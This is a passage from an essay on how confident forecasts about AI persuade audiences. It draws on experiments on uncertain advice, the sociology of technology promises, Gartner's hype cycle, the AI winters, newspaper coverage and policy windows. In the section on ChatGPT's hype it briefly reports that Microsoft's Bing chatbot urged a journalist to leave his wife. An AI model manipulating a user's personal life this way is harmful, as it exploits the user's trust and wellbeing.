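In most of these experiments, a confident adviser also made a more extreme forecast. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated the speaker's manner from the forecast. In eleven studies, 4,806 participants received advice, predicted an uncertain event, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not mind those who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who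 said that one event was more likely than another. When participants chose directly between advisers, most preferred the one whose advice included some uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. The exception was that participants disliked it when a confident-sounding adviser used the word "probably".

An adviser can sound sure of an uncertain forecast. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) give the example of someone whose best guess is that a share will rise by 5%, and who is 95% sure that it will rise by between 1% and 9%. Geoffrey Irving does something similar when he bluntly puts the chance of extinction at 50%. If the laboratory results carry over to forecasts like his, the 50% should not put people off, but a paragraph about how hard such things are to know might do so.

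Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, found that people who were told about the uncertainty around an official figure trusted it and its source only slightly less, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than numbers. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, tested Covid statistics with 10,519 people in several countries and found at most a small loss of trust. But these figures describe measured or modelled quantities, usually with modest ranges. The typical expert's forecast for AGI spans decades, and a range that wide may not convince listeners that the speaker knows the subject.

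Sounding certain seems to make a speaker slightly more persuasive, even when the speaker is an expert. Karmarkar and Tormala had reported in 2010 that experts persuaded people more when they expressed uncertainty and non-experts when they expressed certainty, because the mismatch between speaker and manner drew people's interest. Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion*, repeated one of the original experiments, which used a restaurant recommendation, with 1,018 participants and did not reproduce this pattern. Certainty helped the expert by 0.28 standard deviations and the non-expert by 0.10, though the non-expert's gain might be chance. In the extended experiment as a whole, the gain from certainty was 0.25 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen reader of the confident version would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader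 of the doubtful version about 57 times in 100.

Some listeners reward doubt, though. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. This held for financial advice, product performance and sports results, whether people judged one forecaster or chose between two. Advisers who made several predictions could also look more expert by lowering their average confidence, as long as their confidence varied more from one prediction to the next. So a commentator who is very sure that AI will soon write most software, but much less sure how this will affect employment, might impress a reflective reader more than one who is sure of both. This seems to conflict with the hint from Price and Stone that people who enjoy thinking prefer the overconfident adviser,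 but enjoying hard thought is a different trait from stopping to question a first impression.

### Does the advantage grow as uncertainty grows?

Sounding certain seems like it should make a speaker more persuasive, especially when nobody can calculate the odds and listeners have little else to go on. A proper test would vary how uncertain the situation is and measure the effect of confidence at each level, but few studies come close to that design.

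Sah and colleagues came close to testing whether confidence is more persuasive when the answer is harder to know. Participants guessed strangers' weights with help from an adviser. The gap in persuasion between confident and unconfident advisers was 0.09 when participants got free feedback and 0.33 when they got none. But the study varied what participants knew about the adviser, and the weights were equally hard to guess throughout.

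Francesca Gino and Don Moore varied the difficulty of the task. Participants got advice from fellow participants who generally knew no more than they did, so their best policy was to average their own guess with the advice. According to a summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, people gave advice too much weight on hard tasks and too little on easy ones. People therefore relied more on advice when the task was hard, but this doesn't show that they relied especially on confident advice, because the study compared hard and easy tasks rather than sure and unsure advisers.

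The experiments by Palmeira and Heath address the question more directly and suggest the opposite. Reflective participants preferred a moderately confident adviser to an extremely confident one unless there were signs that the situation was predictable. With these participants, extreme confidence therefore hurt the adviser most when the outcome seemed uncertain.

In the laboratory experiment reported in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, reporters wanted a reputation for being well informed, and evaluators compared each report with what actually happened. Reporters were more likely to tell the truth when the outcome was more uncertain, as theory predicts. A reporter whose evidence contradicts a widely expected outcome risks looking ignorant, and so has a reason to go along with the expectation. When the outcome is open, there is no such expectation to follow. A large share of reports were truthful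 even when reporters stood to gain by lying. These results depend on evaluators seeing the outcome and checking reports against it, which the audience for a forecast about 2050 cannot do.

The best-known evidence that uncertainty favours forceful speakers comes from politics. Kakkar and Sivanathan (2017) compared support for dominant leaders, who get their way through assertiveness and control, with support for prestigious leaders, whom people follow out of respect for their skill. Participants rated Donald Trump as more dominant than Hillary Clinton. The researchers then measured economic uncertainty in each voter's neighbourhood using its poverty, unemployment and housing vacancy rates. They report in Scientific American that voters in areas with more economic uncertainty were more likely to prefer Trump, after controlling for income and population density. A second study of 1,400 people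 across all 50 states found the same tendency when the leader was an unnamed candidate in a local election, and World Values Survey data on 138,323 people in 69 countries also supported it.

The samples are large, and the pattern held from neighbourhoods up to countries, but there are problems with what the studies measured. An index of poverty, unemployment and empty houses tracks hardship at least as well as uncertainty, and life in a poor neighbourhood can be entirely predictable. Dominance is also different from certainty, since a dominant politician may make no forecast at all. And because the studies were observational, something else about poorer areas could also explain the vote.

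Zhu and Yan (2025), in *From Reading to Following*, trace the idea back to evolution. They say people in modern society generally prefer prestigious leaders, but traits that signal dominance gain support in unpredictable, adverse or threatening environments. This groups unpredictability with danger, and a forecaster of AI would want to separate the two. If danger is what makes dominant leaders more appealing, a frightening forecast could increase their appeal even if everyone were certain it was right.

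The evidence supports only the claim that confidence persuades more when listeners cannot check the speaker. Whether uncertainty about the future alone has the same effect remains open, and the result for reflective thinkers is a reason to doubt it. With AI, uncertainty and the inability to check usually occur together, because the forecasts experts disagree on most are often also the ones nobody can check for decades.

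### Which laboratory conditions apply to AI forecasts

The condition without feedback closely matches claims about the distant future. A forecast of AGI by 2050 will not be settled for decades, and a forecast of extinction can never be confirmed to an audience because nobody would be left. The condition is a poor match for short-range claims, such as whether a model will reach a certain test score by the end of the year, because anyone can look up the result. Even so, the cost of a lottery ticket was enough to stop most of the participants from checking, and checking an AI forecaster takes much more effort. Someone has to find the old statement and settle what it meant, which is hard when forecasters define AGI in different ways. The weight experiment avoided this problem because it stated the adviser's error as a number of bands.

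Long periods are harder to reproduce in an experiment. Sah and colleagues measured persuasion over a handful of photographs, while a forecast about AI may have to stay persuasive for years. A long horizon protects a confident speaker from being proved wrong, but it also gives listeners time to hear other people, forget who said what, or lose interest. Experiments this short can't show which of these effects matters more.

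Company leaders who compete for investors, and commentators who compete for readers, are in a similar position to the rival sellers in the market. But those sellers were all estimating the same weight, and buyers chose between them without seeing their estimates. In public debate, people hear the forecasts for free, and the forecasts contradict one another. A listener who hears an enthusiast and a sceptic, each completely sure, can't use confidence to choose between them and may settle somewhere in the middle, as Charles and Kendall's participants did. Confidence would then help a speaker most with audiences that hear only one side.

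Participants in several of these studies could also win money for accurate answers, and they had no personal stake in how much the strangers in the photographs weighed. Few members of the public gain anything by correctly predicting when AGI will arrive. A shareholder in an AI company, or a translator who fears for her job, may badly want a particular forecast to be true, and advisers in the weight-guessing studies never had to persuade such a listener.

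## How do promises about a technology change what gets built?

A forecast about a technology can change the technology, because engineers, investors and ministers act on it. If enough of them expect a new kind of battery to replace petrol, money and graduates move into battery research, and the battery becomes more likely to succeed. Sociologists call such a forecast performative because it helps to bring about what it describes.

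The sociology of expectations, a field that took shape in the 1990s, studies how promises about a technology affect its development. It defines an expectation as a shared statement about a technology's future that guides action now. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) examines how promises attract investment, talent and legitimacy, which then make those promises more likely to come true. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) argues that promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when nobody can yet show its value but investors have to keep funding it.

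### The promise-requirement cycle

In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) argued that promises turn into requirements. He traced this in a research project at the chemical company Akzo, in the growth of membrane technology (thin barriers that separate one substance from another) and in the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. At Akzo, expectations protected the project and shaped what the researchers worked on.

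The cycle starts with a loose promise, for example that better membranes will make it cheap to purify seawater. Once funders accept the promise, it becomes an agenda. Someone lists the technical problems, and a team gets a budget and a few years to work before it must show results. The agenda then becomes an obligation, because the team has taken money to build a better membrane. When the money runs out, the funders want something concrete. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, notes that the result can fall far short of the original promise, as long as it is convincing enough to win another round of funding. The team then revises its promise and starts again.

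A promise can also oblige people to act even if they never believed it. In 2001 the United States launched a large nanotechnology programme, whose promoters talked of tiny machines and brains connected to computers. Many scientists and European officials were uneasy about these claims, according to Audétat, but the officials thought they had to fund nanotechnology too to stay competitive.

The promise that more computing power will produce more capable models guides much of AI development, and it follows the same steps. Companies that accept it order chips, plan data centres years ahead, and choose research projects that assume the computing power will be there. They then have obligations to meet. OpenAI raised the largest single funding round of any private technology start-up, according to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025), and its investors expect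 models good enough to justify the money. Rivals that doubt the promise still have to consider what will happen if it is right and they have no chips.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites a comparison of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive. According to the comparison, such stories make it hard for a country to change course, because its spending has to earn a return and its leaders have to keep their promises.

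*Democracy versus innovation* (2019) lists the excuses that promoters usually make when a technology disappoints: too little money, too many laws, and a society that was not ready. The excuse about money suits the promise about computing power especially well, because the developer of a disappointing model can always say that it needed a bigger computer.

AI progress over the 18 months that Todd scored exceeded most forecasts, so the promise may have spread because it kept coming true. What people believe affects how much computing power they buy, which partly determines how soon a particular capability arrives. But whether more computing power produces a more capable model depends on how training works, so belief can explain only part of the progress. An executive who raises money by forecasting AGI by 2030 may bring the date forward, but only if more computing power does produce more capable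 models.

An older study comes closer to separating a story from the science behind it. Ulrike Felt compared newspaper coverage of high-temperature superconductivity in the United States, Switzerland, Germany and Austria between 1987 and 1989, soon after physicists at IBM's Zurich laboratory made an important discovery in the field. According to Audétat's account of the study, American newspapers promoted dreams of future technology and stressed competition with Japan. The European newspapers paid more attention to technical details and speculated far less, even in Switzerland, where the discovery was made.

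Felt attributed the difference to funding. American universities knew they depended on public funds and so needed broad public support, whereas in the other countries people saw no need to inform a wider public. With only four countries to compare, other differences between their newspapers might also explain the contrast. But the truth of the physics can't explain it, because the physics was the same in all four.

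### Who sees the doubt?

Newspapers, officials and investors often repeat a promise more confidently than the people who work on the technology. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) argued that confidence in a technology does not simply rise as people get closer to it. His best-known example is the accuracy of American nuclear missiles. The engineers who design a missile's guidance system have considerable doubts because they know which of its assumptions are untested. Officials who rely on the missile and are committed to it have very little doubt, and distant opponents have the most. Barry Goldwater, who wanted the United States to rely on bombers, made the missiles' supposed accuracy an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign. On a graph of doubt against distance from the work, the line dips in the middle, and MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough.

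Talk in the 2010s about AI and jobs fits this graph well. The consultancy McKinsey suggested the coming change would have roughly 3,000 times the impact of the Industrial Revolution. Audétat reports that many computer scientists were uncomfortable with such stories, even though the stories were supposed to help their field. The AI pioneer Rodney Brooks wrote an article about the "seven deadly sins" of AI predictions, and the Swiss computer scientist François Blayo began a public talk by asking his audience to calm down.

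The debate about catastrophe fits less neatly, because the survey that Sandle reported found many AI researchers alarmed enough to want the most advanced work slowed or stopped. MacKenzie's graph shows doubt about whether a technology works as its promoters say, but a researcher may be frightened because she is sure that AI will work and unsure whether anyone can control it. A company that uses AI to answer customers' emails has less reason to think about control, and a distant critic may doubt that the technology works at all. So a survey about how controllable AI is might show the trough, while one about how capable it will become might not.

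Company heads are close to the technology but committed to its success, so they resemble the missile officials more than the engineers. This is consistent with Todd's finding that company heads were the main group to expect too much, though only slightly.

Lahsen found further problems with the graph when she interviewed and observed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they worked with. It was hard to separate the people who made the models from those who used them, and the modellers were sometimes worse than some users at seeing their own models' flaws. AI developers also use their own products heavily. Their familiarity with these products is a reason to listen to them, but it doesn't guarantee that they are the best judges of them.

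### Visions of a future with AGI

Promises about particular projects belong to larger pictures of the future. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim define a sociotechnical imaginary as a picture of a future people want that a society widely shares, its institutions support and its leaders keep acting out in public. They developed the idea by comparing countries. Stephen Hilgartner uses the term "vanguard vision" for the picture held by a smaller group, the people closest to a new technology, who claim the authority to define which futures are possible and desirable.

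*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) applies both ideas to two essays from autumn 2024. Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* is about 1,000 words long and makes flat statements throughout, while Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is ten times as long and full of qualifications. Barkett found that the essays nonetheless work in much the same way. Both men deny being prophets but still make prophecies. They present AGI as the next step in human history, and they concede real risks but fit them into an optimistic story. Each implies that companies like his are essential to a good outcome but doesn't discuss his own company as a business.

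Amodei hedges much more than Altman, but Barkett finds that neither essay allows for a future in which AGI arrives at a different pace, under different rules or under different control. A cautious tone may therefore change little, and readers who notice Amodei's qualifiers may miss that omission.

Rivals have good reason to sound different, so Barkett concludes that the similarity between the essays comes at least partly from the position the two companies share. The essays are not enough to confirm this, as Barkett partly concedes, because Altman and Amodei may have imitated each other or responded to the same market. A researcher could learn more by adding essays from people who know the technology equally well but have nothing to sell. Barkett also did not study how readers responded, so the analysis shows how Altman and Amodei claim authority but not whether readers accepted it.

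Belsunces Gonçalves tries to explain why excitement about AGI has lasted so long, and calls it "deep hype". Ordinary hype is short-lived and often ends in disappointment. AGI has no agreed definition or date, so it is hard to show that the promise has failed. The vagueness also helps promoters attract investors, because people with different hopes can back the same vision. If this argument is right, promoters benefit most from expressing certainty that AGI is coming while leaving it loosely defined.

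Other parts of the paper are less convincing. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that AGI lacks technical feasibility, but by May 2026 a model could usually complete software tasks that take skilled people hours, so investors weren't relying only on a distant vision. The paper also presents AGI's promoters as libertarians and longtermists who reject democratic regulation. Longtermists hold that protecting future generations should be a central moral concern. That description doesn't fit everyone who expects AGI to transform civilisation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, wants governments to jointly halt or strictly regulate AI development.

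Oldenburg and Papyshev compared a text setting out MIRI's position with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which treats regulation as an enemy of progress, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which wants marginalised communities to decide what technology is for. They conclude that each camp treats AI's path as predetermined, which pushes policy towards central control, no regulation, or a belief that reform is futile.

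Their own account of the texts only partly supports this, since MIRI believes governments can still stop AI and DAIR's researchers say communities can reshape or refuse it. The comparison is also small, with only one text per camp. But it does show that a story can narrow the range of policies its believers consider even if they don't think the future is fixed.

### Why alarming stories attract money

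Most promises about technology are optimistic, but pessimistic ones can raise money too. Audétat's main example is a 2013 paper by two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. They assessed 702 American occupations, using estimates of what AI and robots would soon be able to do, and concluded that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation. A few months later, a Huffington Post headline turned this estimate of risk in one country into a prediction that "47% of all jobs will be automated by 2034". The figure then spread through newspapers, television and social media. In 2017 a pupil of about sixteen told Audétat that his schooling would be useless because machines would soon be able to do everything.

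In 2014 the Pew Research Center published experts' predictions that new jobs would make up for the ones lost. Audétat reports that the press almost ignored them, probably because they contained no striking figure. This is the closest case in the literature on promises to a confident story and a hedged one competing on the same subject at the same time. But the confident story was bad news and the hedged one was mixed, so we can't tell how much confidence affected the press coverage.

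Audétat thinks pessimism succeeded because optimistic promises had come to seem too good to be true. From the late 1990s, promoters promised to cure cancer, slow ageing and build machines atom by atom. A story of disruption was more credible and attracted more attention.

Investors could use a forecast of job losses to estimate how much AI might be worth, because employers save the wages of the workers they replace. In 2015 the bank Merrill Lynch predicted that AI's annual impact could reach $14 trillion to $33 trillion by 2025, including $8 trillion in lower employment costs in manufacturing and healthcare. Governments felt pressure to produce AI strategies to compete.

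Vicsek (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, examined the main expert positions on how AI will affect work and found that they treated technology as the driver of change and obscured how uncertain the future is. Vicsek argues that such accounts make some conversations about work possible and hinder others. If people think technology alone decides how many jobs survive, they have little reason to discuss what employers and governments might choose.

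Improvements in AI could also explain the investment that Audétat attributes to alarming forecasts. Software based on neural networks, the technique behind today's models, had begun to translate text better than older methods, and investors might have backed it without any frightening forecast. Alarm did not keep investors away, but this case is not evidence that it attracted them.

An alarming story about a technology may even speed up its development. H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free* describes a war in which atomic bombs cause mass destruction. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in the early 1930s, and according to Audétat it encouraged him to continue his research and to warn that an atomic bomb had to be ready before the Nazis had one. A government that takes warnings about superintelligence seriously could decide to build it before a rival does.

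### Does the theory explain too much?

A sociologist can easily say that a technology succeeded because people believed in it, or that it failed because its promoters did not meet their requirements. Because this theory fits both outcomes equally well, it doesn't explain either one. Its defenders can reply that promises have effects before anyone knows the outcome. For example, van Lente could see expectations protecting the Akzo project whether or not its product would ever sell. This is good evidence that promises direct effort, but it can't show what the same people would have built without the promise.

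The theory also has trouble with failed promises, because few of them leave much of a record. That makes it hard to say how often a confident promise is fulfilled. Researchers in the field do consider failures. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars who began working together in 2002, stresses that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to what follows, and Audétat suspects that failed promises are much more common than ventures that reach the market.

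Not every project fits this cycle. Some produced results but lost their funding because they did not attract venture capitalists or because they threatened established interests. Others kept their funding without ever producing the promised breakthrough. Audétat's explanation is that popular promises put more pressure on funders, whether the public is enthusiastic or worried. This is plausible, but it helps predict which projects will keep their funding only if researchers measure popularity before funders decide. A better test would list every promise made in a field in one year, including the cautious ones, and track the funding for a decade.

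Another objection is that the theory can treat every forecast, even an honest one, as a bid for resources. Barkett considers a simple version of this view, in which executives call AGI inevitable to keep their companies' valuations high and talk about humanity to keep regulators friendly. Barkett thinks this is partly right but incomplete. A chief executive who writes an essay as a steward of humanity's future helps to create that role, and the essay then seems to express the interests of someone who already holds it. If so, making companies disclose their financial interests would not remove the executives' authority. But an executive who only wanted to reassure investors might write the same essay, so it is impossible to tell from the text alone which account is right.

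Sociologists of expectations can also answer that they study what forecasts do, and that a sincere forecast can move as much money as a cynical one. This avoids casting suspicion on honest forecasters, but it leaves open whether their forecasts are right, which is what a government most needs to know. A flood warning gets people to fill sandbags whether or not the river is rising. If the river does rise and the sandbags keep the water out, people may remember the warning as a false alarm.

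## Do confident stories about AI rise and fall in a regular cycle?

Investors and customers eventually learn whether a technology does what its promoters promised. The best-known account of what happens then is the hype cycle, a proposed pattern in which expectations rise to a peak, collapse and partly recover. Gartner, an American firm that advises companies on technology, introduced it in 1995 and still sells charts that place technologies along the curve. If the pattern were regular, a reader could use AI's position on the curve to decide how far to discount a confident story about AI and to predict roughly when the story would lose its audience.

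### Gartner's curve

The cycle starts with a trigger, such as a breakthrough or a public demonstration, usually before usable products exist. Journalists speculate about what the technology will change, start-ups enter the market, and expectations rise to what Gartner calls the Peak of Inflated Expectations. Early products then disappoint, press coverage turns negative, and interest falls into the Trough of Disillusionment. Some suppliers fail while others fix their products. As customers learn what the technology is good for, it climbs the Slope of Enlightenment. It reaches the Plateau of Productivity when about 30% of its intended users have adopted it or are adopting it.

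Gartner has renamed the vertical axis of its hype cycle. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) labelled it "visibility", which anyone can measure, for example by counting news articles. Gartner's Mark Raskino later explained in The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'* that his colleagues had come to see visibility as a symptom, so they changed the label to "expectations", meaning people's belief in the technology's future value. That belief is much harder to measure than news coverage. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Oil and Gas, 2024* (2024) still uses "expectations".

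Gartner's analysts place each technology on the chart by consensus. Linden and Fenn explain that the analysts rely mostly on the level of hype in the early phases and give it less weight later, as evidence about performance and adoption builds up. A high point on the left therefore means that people are excited, while one on the right means roughly that the product works and sells. Because the second rise comes close to describing any successful product, the first rise and the fall are the parts that need testing.

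### Do technologies follow it?

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 technologies through Gartner's energy industry charts from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels, and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it), they compared Gartner's account with the number of news articles and online searches. They strongly criticized Gartner's method and recommended that Gartner build a mathematical model so that its analysts could measure a technology's position instead of judging it. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's own records for hype cycles and found inconsistencies. They still thought peaks, disappointments and recoveries were worth looking for, but suggested fitting them into existing models of how technologies develop, without necessarily keeping Gartner's model.

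*Comparing technological hype cycles* (Van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) compares internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity. All three went through a period of hype, but its shape varied a great deal. Van Lente and colleagues attribute part of the variation to expectations at different levels. For instance, a failed trial can discredit a company's promise about one treatment while doctors and investors keep their faith in the field as a whole.

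The closest thing to a count of how often technologies follow the cycle is an informal review of two decades of Gartner's charts by the technology investor Michael Mullany. According to the company blog of Virgin Media Business, he found only a handful of technologies, among them natural-language search and electronic ink, that Gartner had spotted early and that then moved even roughly as predicted from start to finish. One of his examples is easy to check against Gartner's own writing. The first chart, in 1995, placed speech recognition on the plateau, but in 2003 Linden and Fenn placed desktop speech recognition in the trough. Mullany thinks the technology matured only with the neural networks of the mid-2010s.

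Linden and Fenn knew that many technologies do not follow the curve, and they named the exceptions. "Fast-track" technologies, such as text messaging, skip the peak and the trough. "Ghosts" stay in the trough for years and may never leave it. "Phoenixes", which include AI, keep cycling between enthusiasm and disillusionment. With this many exceptions, almost any history fits the model. The sociology of expectations has the same problem, since it can fit both promises that succeed and promises that fail.

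### The AI winters

People who work in AI call the slumps in its funding "winters", and usually count two.

AI's founders expected quick success, and in 1965 one of them, Herbert Simon, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. American agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation by 1966, when an official committee reported that human translators were still cheaper and more accurate. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that no part of AI had produced the impact its founders had promised. He argued that methods that solved small puzzles failed on realistic problems because the number of possibilities grew too large. British support for AI then shrank to a few universities.

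Lighthill was largely right about the methods of his day. People who concluded that the whole approach had failed were also telling a confident story, and parts of it turned out to be wrong. Today's models are neural networks, which American researchers had rejected at the end of the 1960s.

The first AI winter also depended on the country. Hirsch-Kreinsen (2023), in *Artificial intelligence*, traced the German history through documents and 19 interviews, and found that the criticism in Britain and America hardly affected Germany. Researchers there held their first organised meeting on AI in Bonn in February 1975, two years after Lighthill's report, when the research minister was calling information technology a key to future growth. German and British researchers had much the same programs, so the programs' performance alone can't explain why British funders lost interest while German funders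 gained it.

The next promise was commercial and centred on expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, for example to diagnose a disease or find minerals. In 1980 the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum told the German Informatics Society that these systems had great economic potential. Japan launched its Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers suited to this kind of reasoning, and spent more than 50 billion yen on it over the following decade. Other governments did not want to fall behind. Britain, which had cut AI research after the Lighthill report, joined with industry to commit £350 million to advanced computing under the Alvey programme.

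By the end of the 1980s, businesses could see that expert systems did far less than they had expected. Hirsch-Kreinsen describes German companies cutting their AI research sharply, private funding for the AI institutes running out, and officials growing sceptical. German researchers then pursued modest goals through the 1990s and most of the 2000s, until the success of neural networks after 2010 led to a new grand promise about industry, society and the climate. A new confident story followed each collapse, but the gap was about seven years after Lighthill and about twenty after the expert systems.

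Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the word "winter". AI is a bundle of techniques, and some of them kept improving while money was short, which made a revival possible. The word also suggests that another winter must come, as the season does every year. Galanos thinks hype moves from one group to another more than it fades. He interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain. Many admitted that they had to exaggerate slightly to win funding, though they also worried that hype would lead people to expect more than they could deliver. This helps to explain why bold promises return after a collapse, since researchers who hedge their applications compete with others who don't.

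### Newspapers before ChatGPT

According to the hype cycle, excited coverage is followed by disappointed coverage, but few researchers had checked whether newspaper coverage of AI followed this pattern. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles about AI from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, published between July 2021 and June 2022. Three trained graduate students recorded, among other things, whether each article stressed benefits or costs, whether it contained extravagant expectations, and whether it described AI as falling short of earlier expectations.

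Most articles contained neither hype nor disappointment, and disappointment was more common than hype. Nine in ten were mainly about the present. Benefits outweighed drawbacks in 46% of articles, and drawbacks outweighed benefits in 37%. Only five articles mentioned massive job losses, though the forecast that 47% of American jobs were at risk had circulated in the press a few years earlier. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Extravagant claims usually took up a sentence or two and tended to come from people in the industry who were developing the product in question.

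Articles that quoted people with a stake in the AI product under discussion tended to be more favourable. Of the 52 articles that quoted only such people, 71% stressed benefits, compared with 12% of the 41 that quoted nobody with a stake. The stake mattered for university researchers as well as for company staff. The comparison can't show that the quotations caused the tone, because a reporter planning a favourable article about a new product would naturally call the company that makes it. It fits the rival explanation that stories spread because someone promotes them. But a fifth of the articles that quoted only people with a stake still stressed costs, so reporters could push back.

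Vicsek and colleagues also counted articles in the three newspapers from 2010 to 2024. They found very few until 2015. The number then rose to a peak in 2019, declined, and surged much higher in 2023. The sample covers part of that decline, and in June 2022 the Wall Street Journal ran an article saying that the hype about AI did not always match reality. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later, so a reader who took the cooler coverage as a sign that the excitement was over would soon have been proved wrong.

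### How ChatGPT drew its crowd

In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) studied the hype that followed ChatGPT's release. He read 86 New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024, the websites of six companies that offer chatbots, and public statements by 17 prominent people, including Sam Altman and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He found four themes that together made up the hype.

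Companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge, and OpenAI's page invited users to ask anything, although the programs worked by predicting text and often got facts wrong. Writers then focused on the chatbots' uncanny side, especially after the journalist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged him to leave his wife. Reporters also portrayed the companies' rivalry as a battle. Bareis notes that the New York Times pushed this theme harder than the chief executives did, and that Google's Sundar Pichai told the paper the word "race" sometimes worried him. The last theme was the choice between salvation and apocalypse, which Bareis finds both in Altman's writing about superintelligence and in the 2023 open letters on pausing AI and on extinction. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in a speech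 to the European Parliament in September 2023.

In this account, hope and fear draw attention to the same product, so a warning about it can also promote it. In *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview with three people who study hype, Bareis goes further and says that critics also feed hype by using up attention that other problems need. He advises denying the loudest promoters a stage, which would be harmful if some of them turned out to be right.

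Bareis's method cannot test whether the claims about AI were false, because he defines hype as exaggerated and implausible from the start. He treats talk of extinction as speculation, but the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an AI catastrophe a small but real chance. His articles all came from one newspaper, and he picked them by hand from several hundred search results. His best comparison is between ChatGPT and BlenderBot, a chatbot that Meta had released a few months earlier, which also made things up but flopped. Bareis credits ChatGPT's success to OpenAI's bold launch and the program's inviting design. But the two programs were not equally good, so people may simply have preferred the better one.

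The two studies used different methods, so together they don't clearly show disappointment followed by hype. Vicsek and colleagues also cite conflicting findings on the coverage after ChatGPT. Some researchers found more emphasis on risk than before, while another found that positive coverage still dominated.

### Why the curve is a poor clock

Linden and Fenn estimate that a fast technology takes two to four years to cross the whole curve, a normal one five to eight, and a slow one ten to twenty. If the release of ChatGPT was the trigger, AI could reach the plateau anywhere between 2024 and 2042. Gartner now says three to five years is typical and that some innovations drop off the curve before the end. The peak is also hard to recognise when it comes, because a higher one may follow, as 2023 followed 2019 in the three newspapers.

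Sceptics can still use the curve to claim confidently that a trough always comes, and enthusiasts can use it to claim that a recovery always follows. Linden and Fenn encouraged this by writing that most technologies "will inevitably progress" through overenthusiasm and disillusionment. Steinert and Leifer report that the curve strongly influences large companies' technology strategy and investment, so forecasting a trough could help cause one.

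Sceptics who declared in 2025 that AI was past its peak were applying the hype cycle to a technology that kept improving. In the trough of Gartner's cycle, products fail in public and interest wanes. But in August 2025 Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Software Engineering, 2025* (2025) described AI-driven innovations arriving every week and moving through the cycle faster than ever. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos went on improving in 2026, and progress outran most of the forecasts that Todd scored. Promoters also kept making confident predictions. Hendrix opens with a clip of Elon Musk predicting AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest.

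Much of the public has still become more negative about AI, but for a different reason than customers do in the trough of Gartner's curve. Those customers complain that the technology does too little, while most Americans think AI is moving too fast.

One problem with drawing the cycle as a single line is that it combines several things that can move separately: what the models can do, how much people write about them, what investors expect, and what customers get for their money. Share prices could collapse while the models keep improving, just as newspapers became less enthusiastic about AI in the year before ChatGPT. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski (2024), in *Promises and Myths of Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI to spread incrementally until it becomes routine, with new and exaggerated promises all the way. The steps since then have been larger than "incremental" suggests, but their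 forecast doesn't depend on a trough or on the promises stopping when one of them fails.

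## Why do lawmakers take up clear stories?

Lawmakers hear the same promises and warnings about AI as investors do, but they also have to vote on hundreds of other subjects. Some American state legislatures meet for only a month a year, and a member may face a bill on facial recognition in the same week as the school budget. Research on communicating with lawmakers under these conditions suggests that a clear account of a problem and its remedy helps, but it is much harder to establish whether sounding sure also helps.

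### Policy windows

In a 1984 book, the American political scientist John Kingdon argued that governments change course when three separate streams of activity meet. In the first, people debate which conditions count as problems, and a dramatic event or a worrying statistic may settle the debate. In the second, specialists develop solutions and drop those that look unworkable or conflict with too many people's values. The third is politics, which includes the public mood, pressure from interest groups and who holds office. A policy window is the short period when a problem, a ready solution and political will coincide.

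Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that most policy windows close before anyone uses them. Attention often shifts to another problem before officials can consider their options from scratch, so a solution usually has to exist before the problem makes the news. This favours people who can quickly state what is wrong and what to do about it. An expert who offers a minister six possible outcomes and a research plan may be right, but the minister may have moved on by the time the research is finished.

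Kingdon's theory deals with ambiguity. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis define this as having more than one way of thinking about the same problem. Ambiguity is different from deep uncertainty, because even someone who knew exactly how capable AI would be in 2035 could treat it as a matter for the trade ministry, the labour ministry or the army. A speaker can use a clear story to settle which of these it is without claiming to know the odds.

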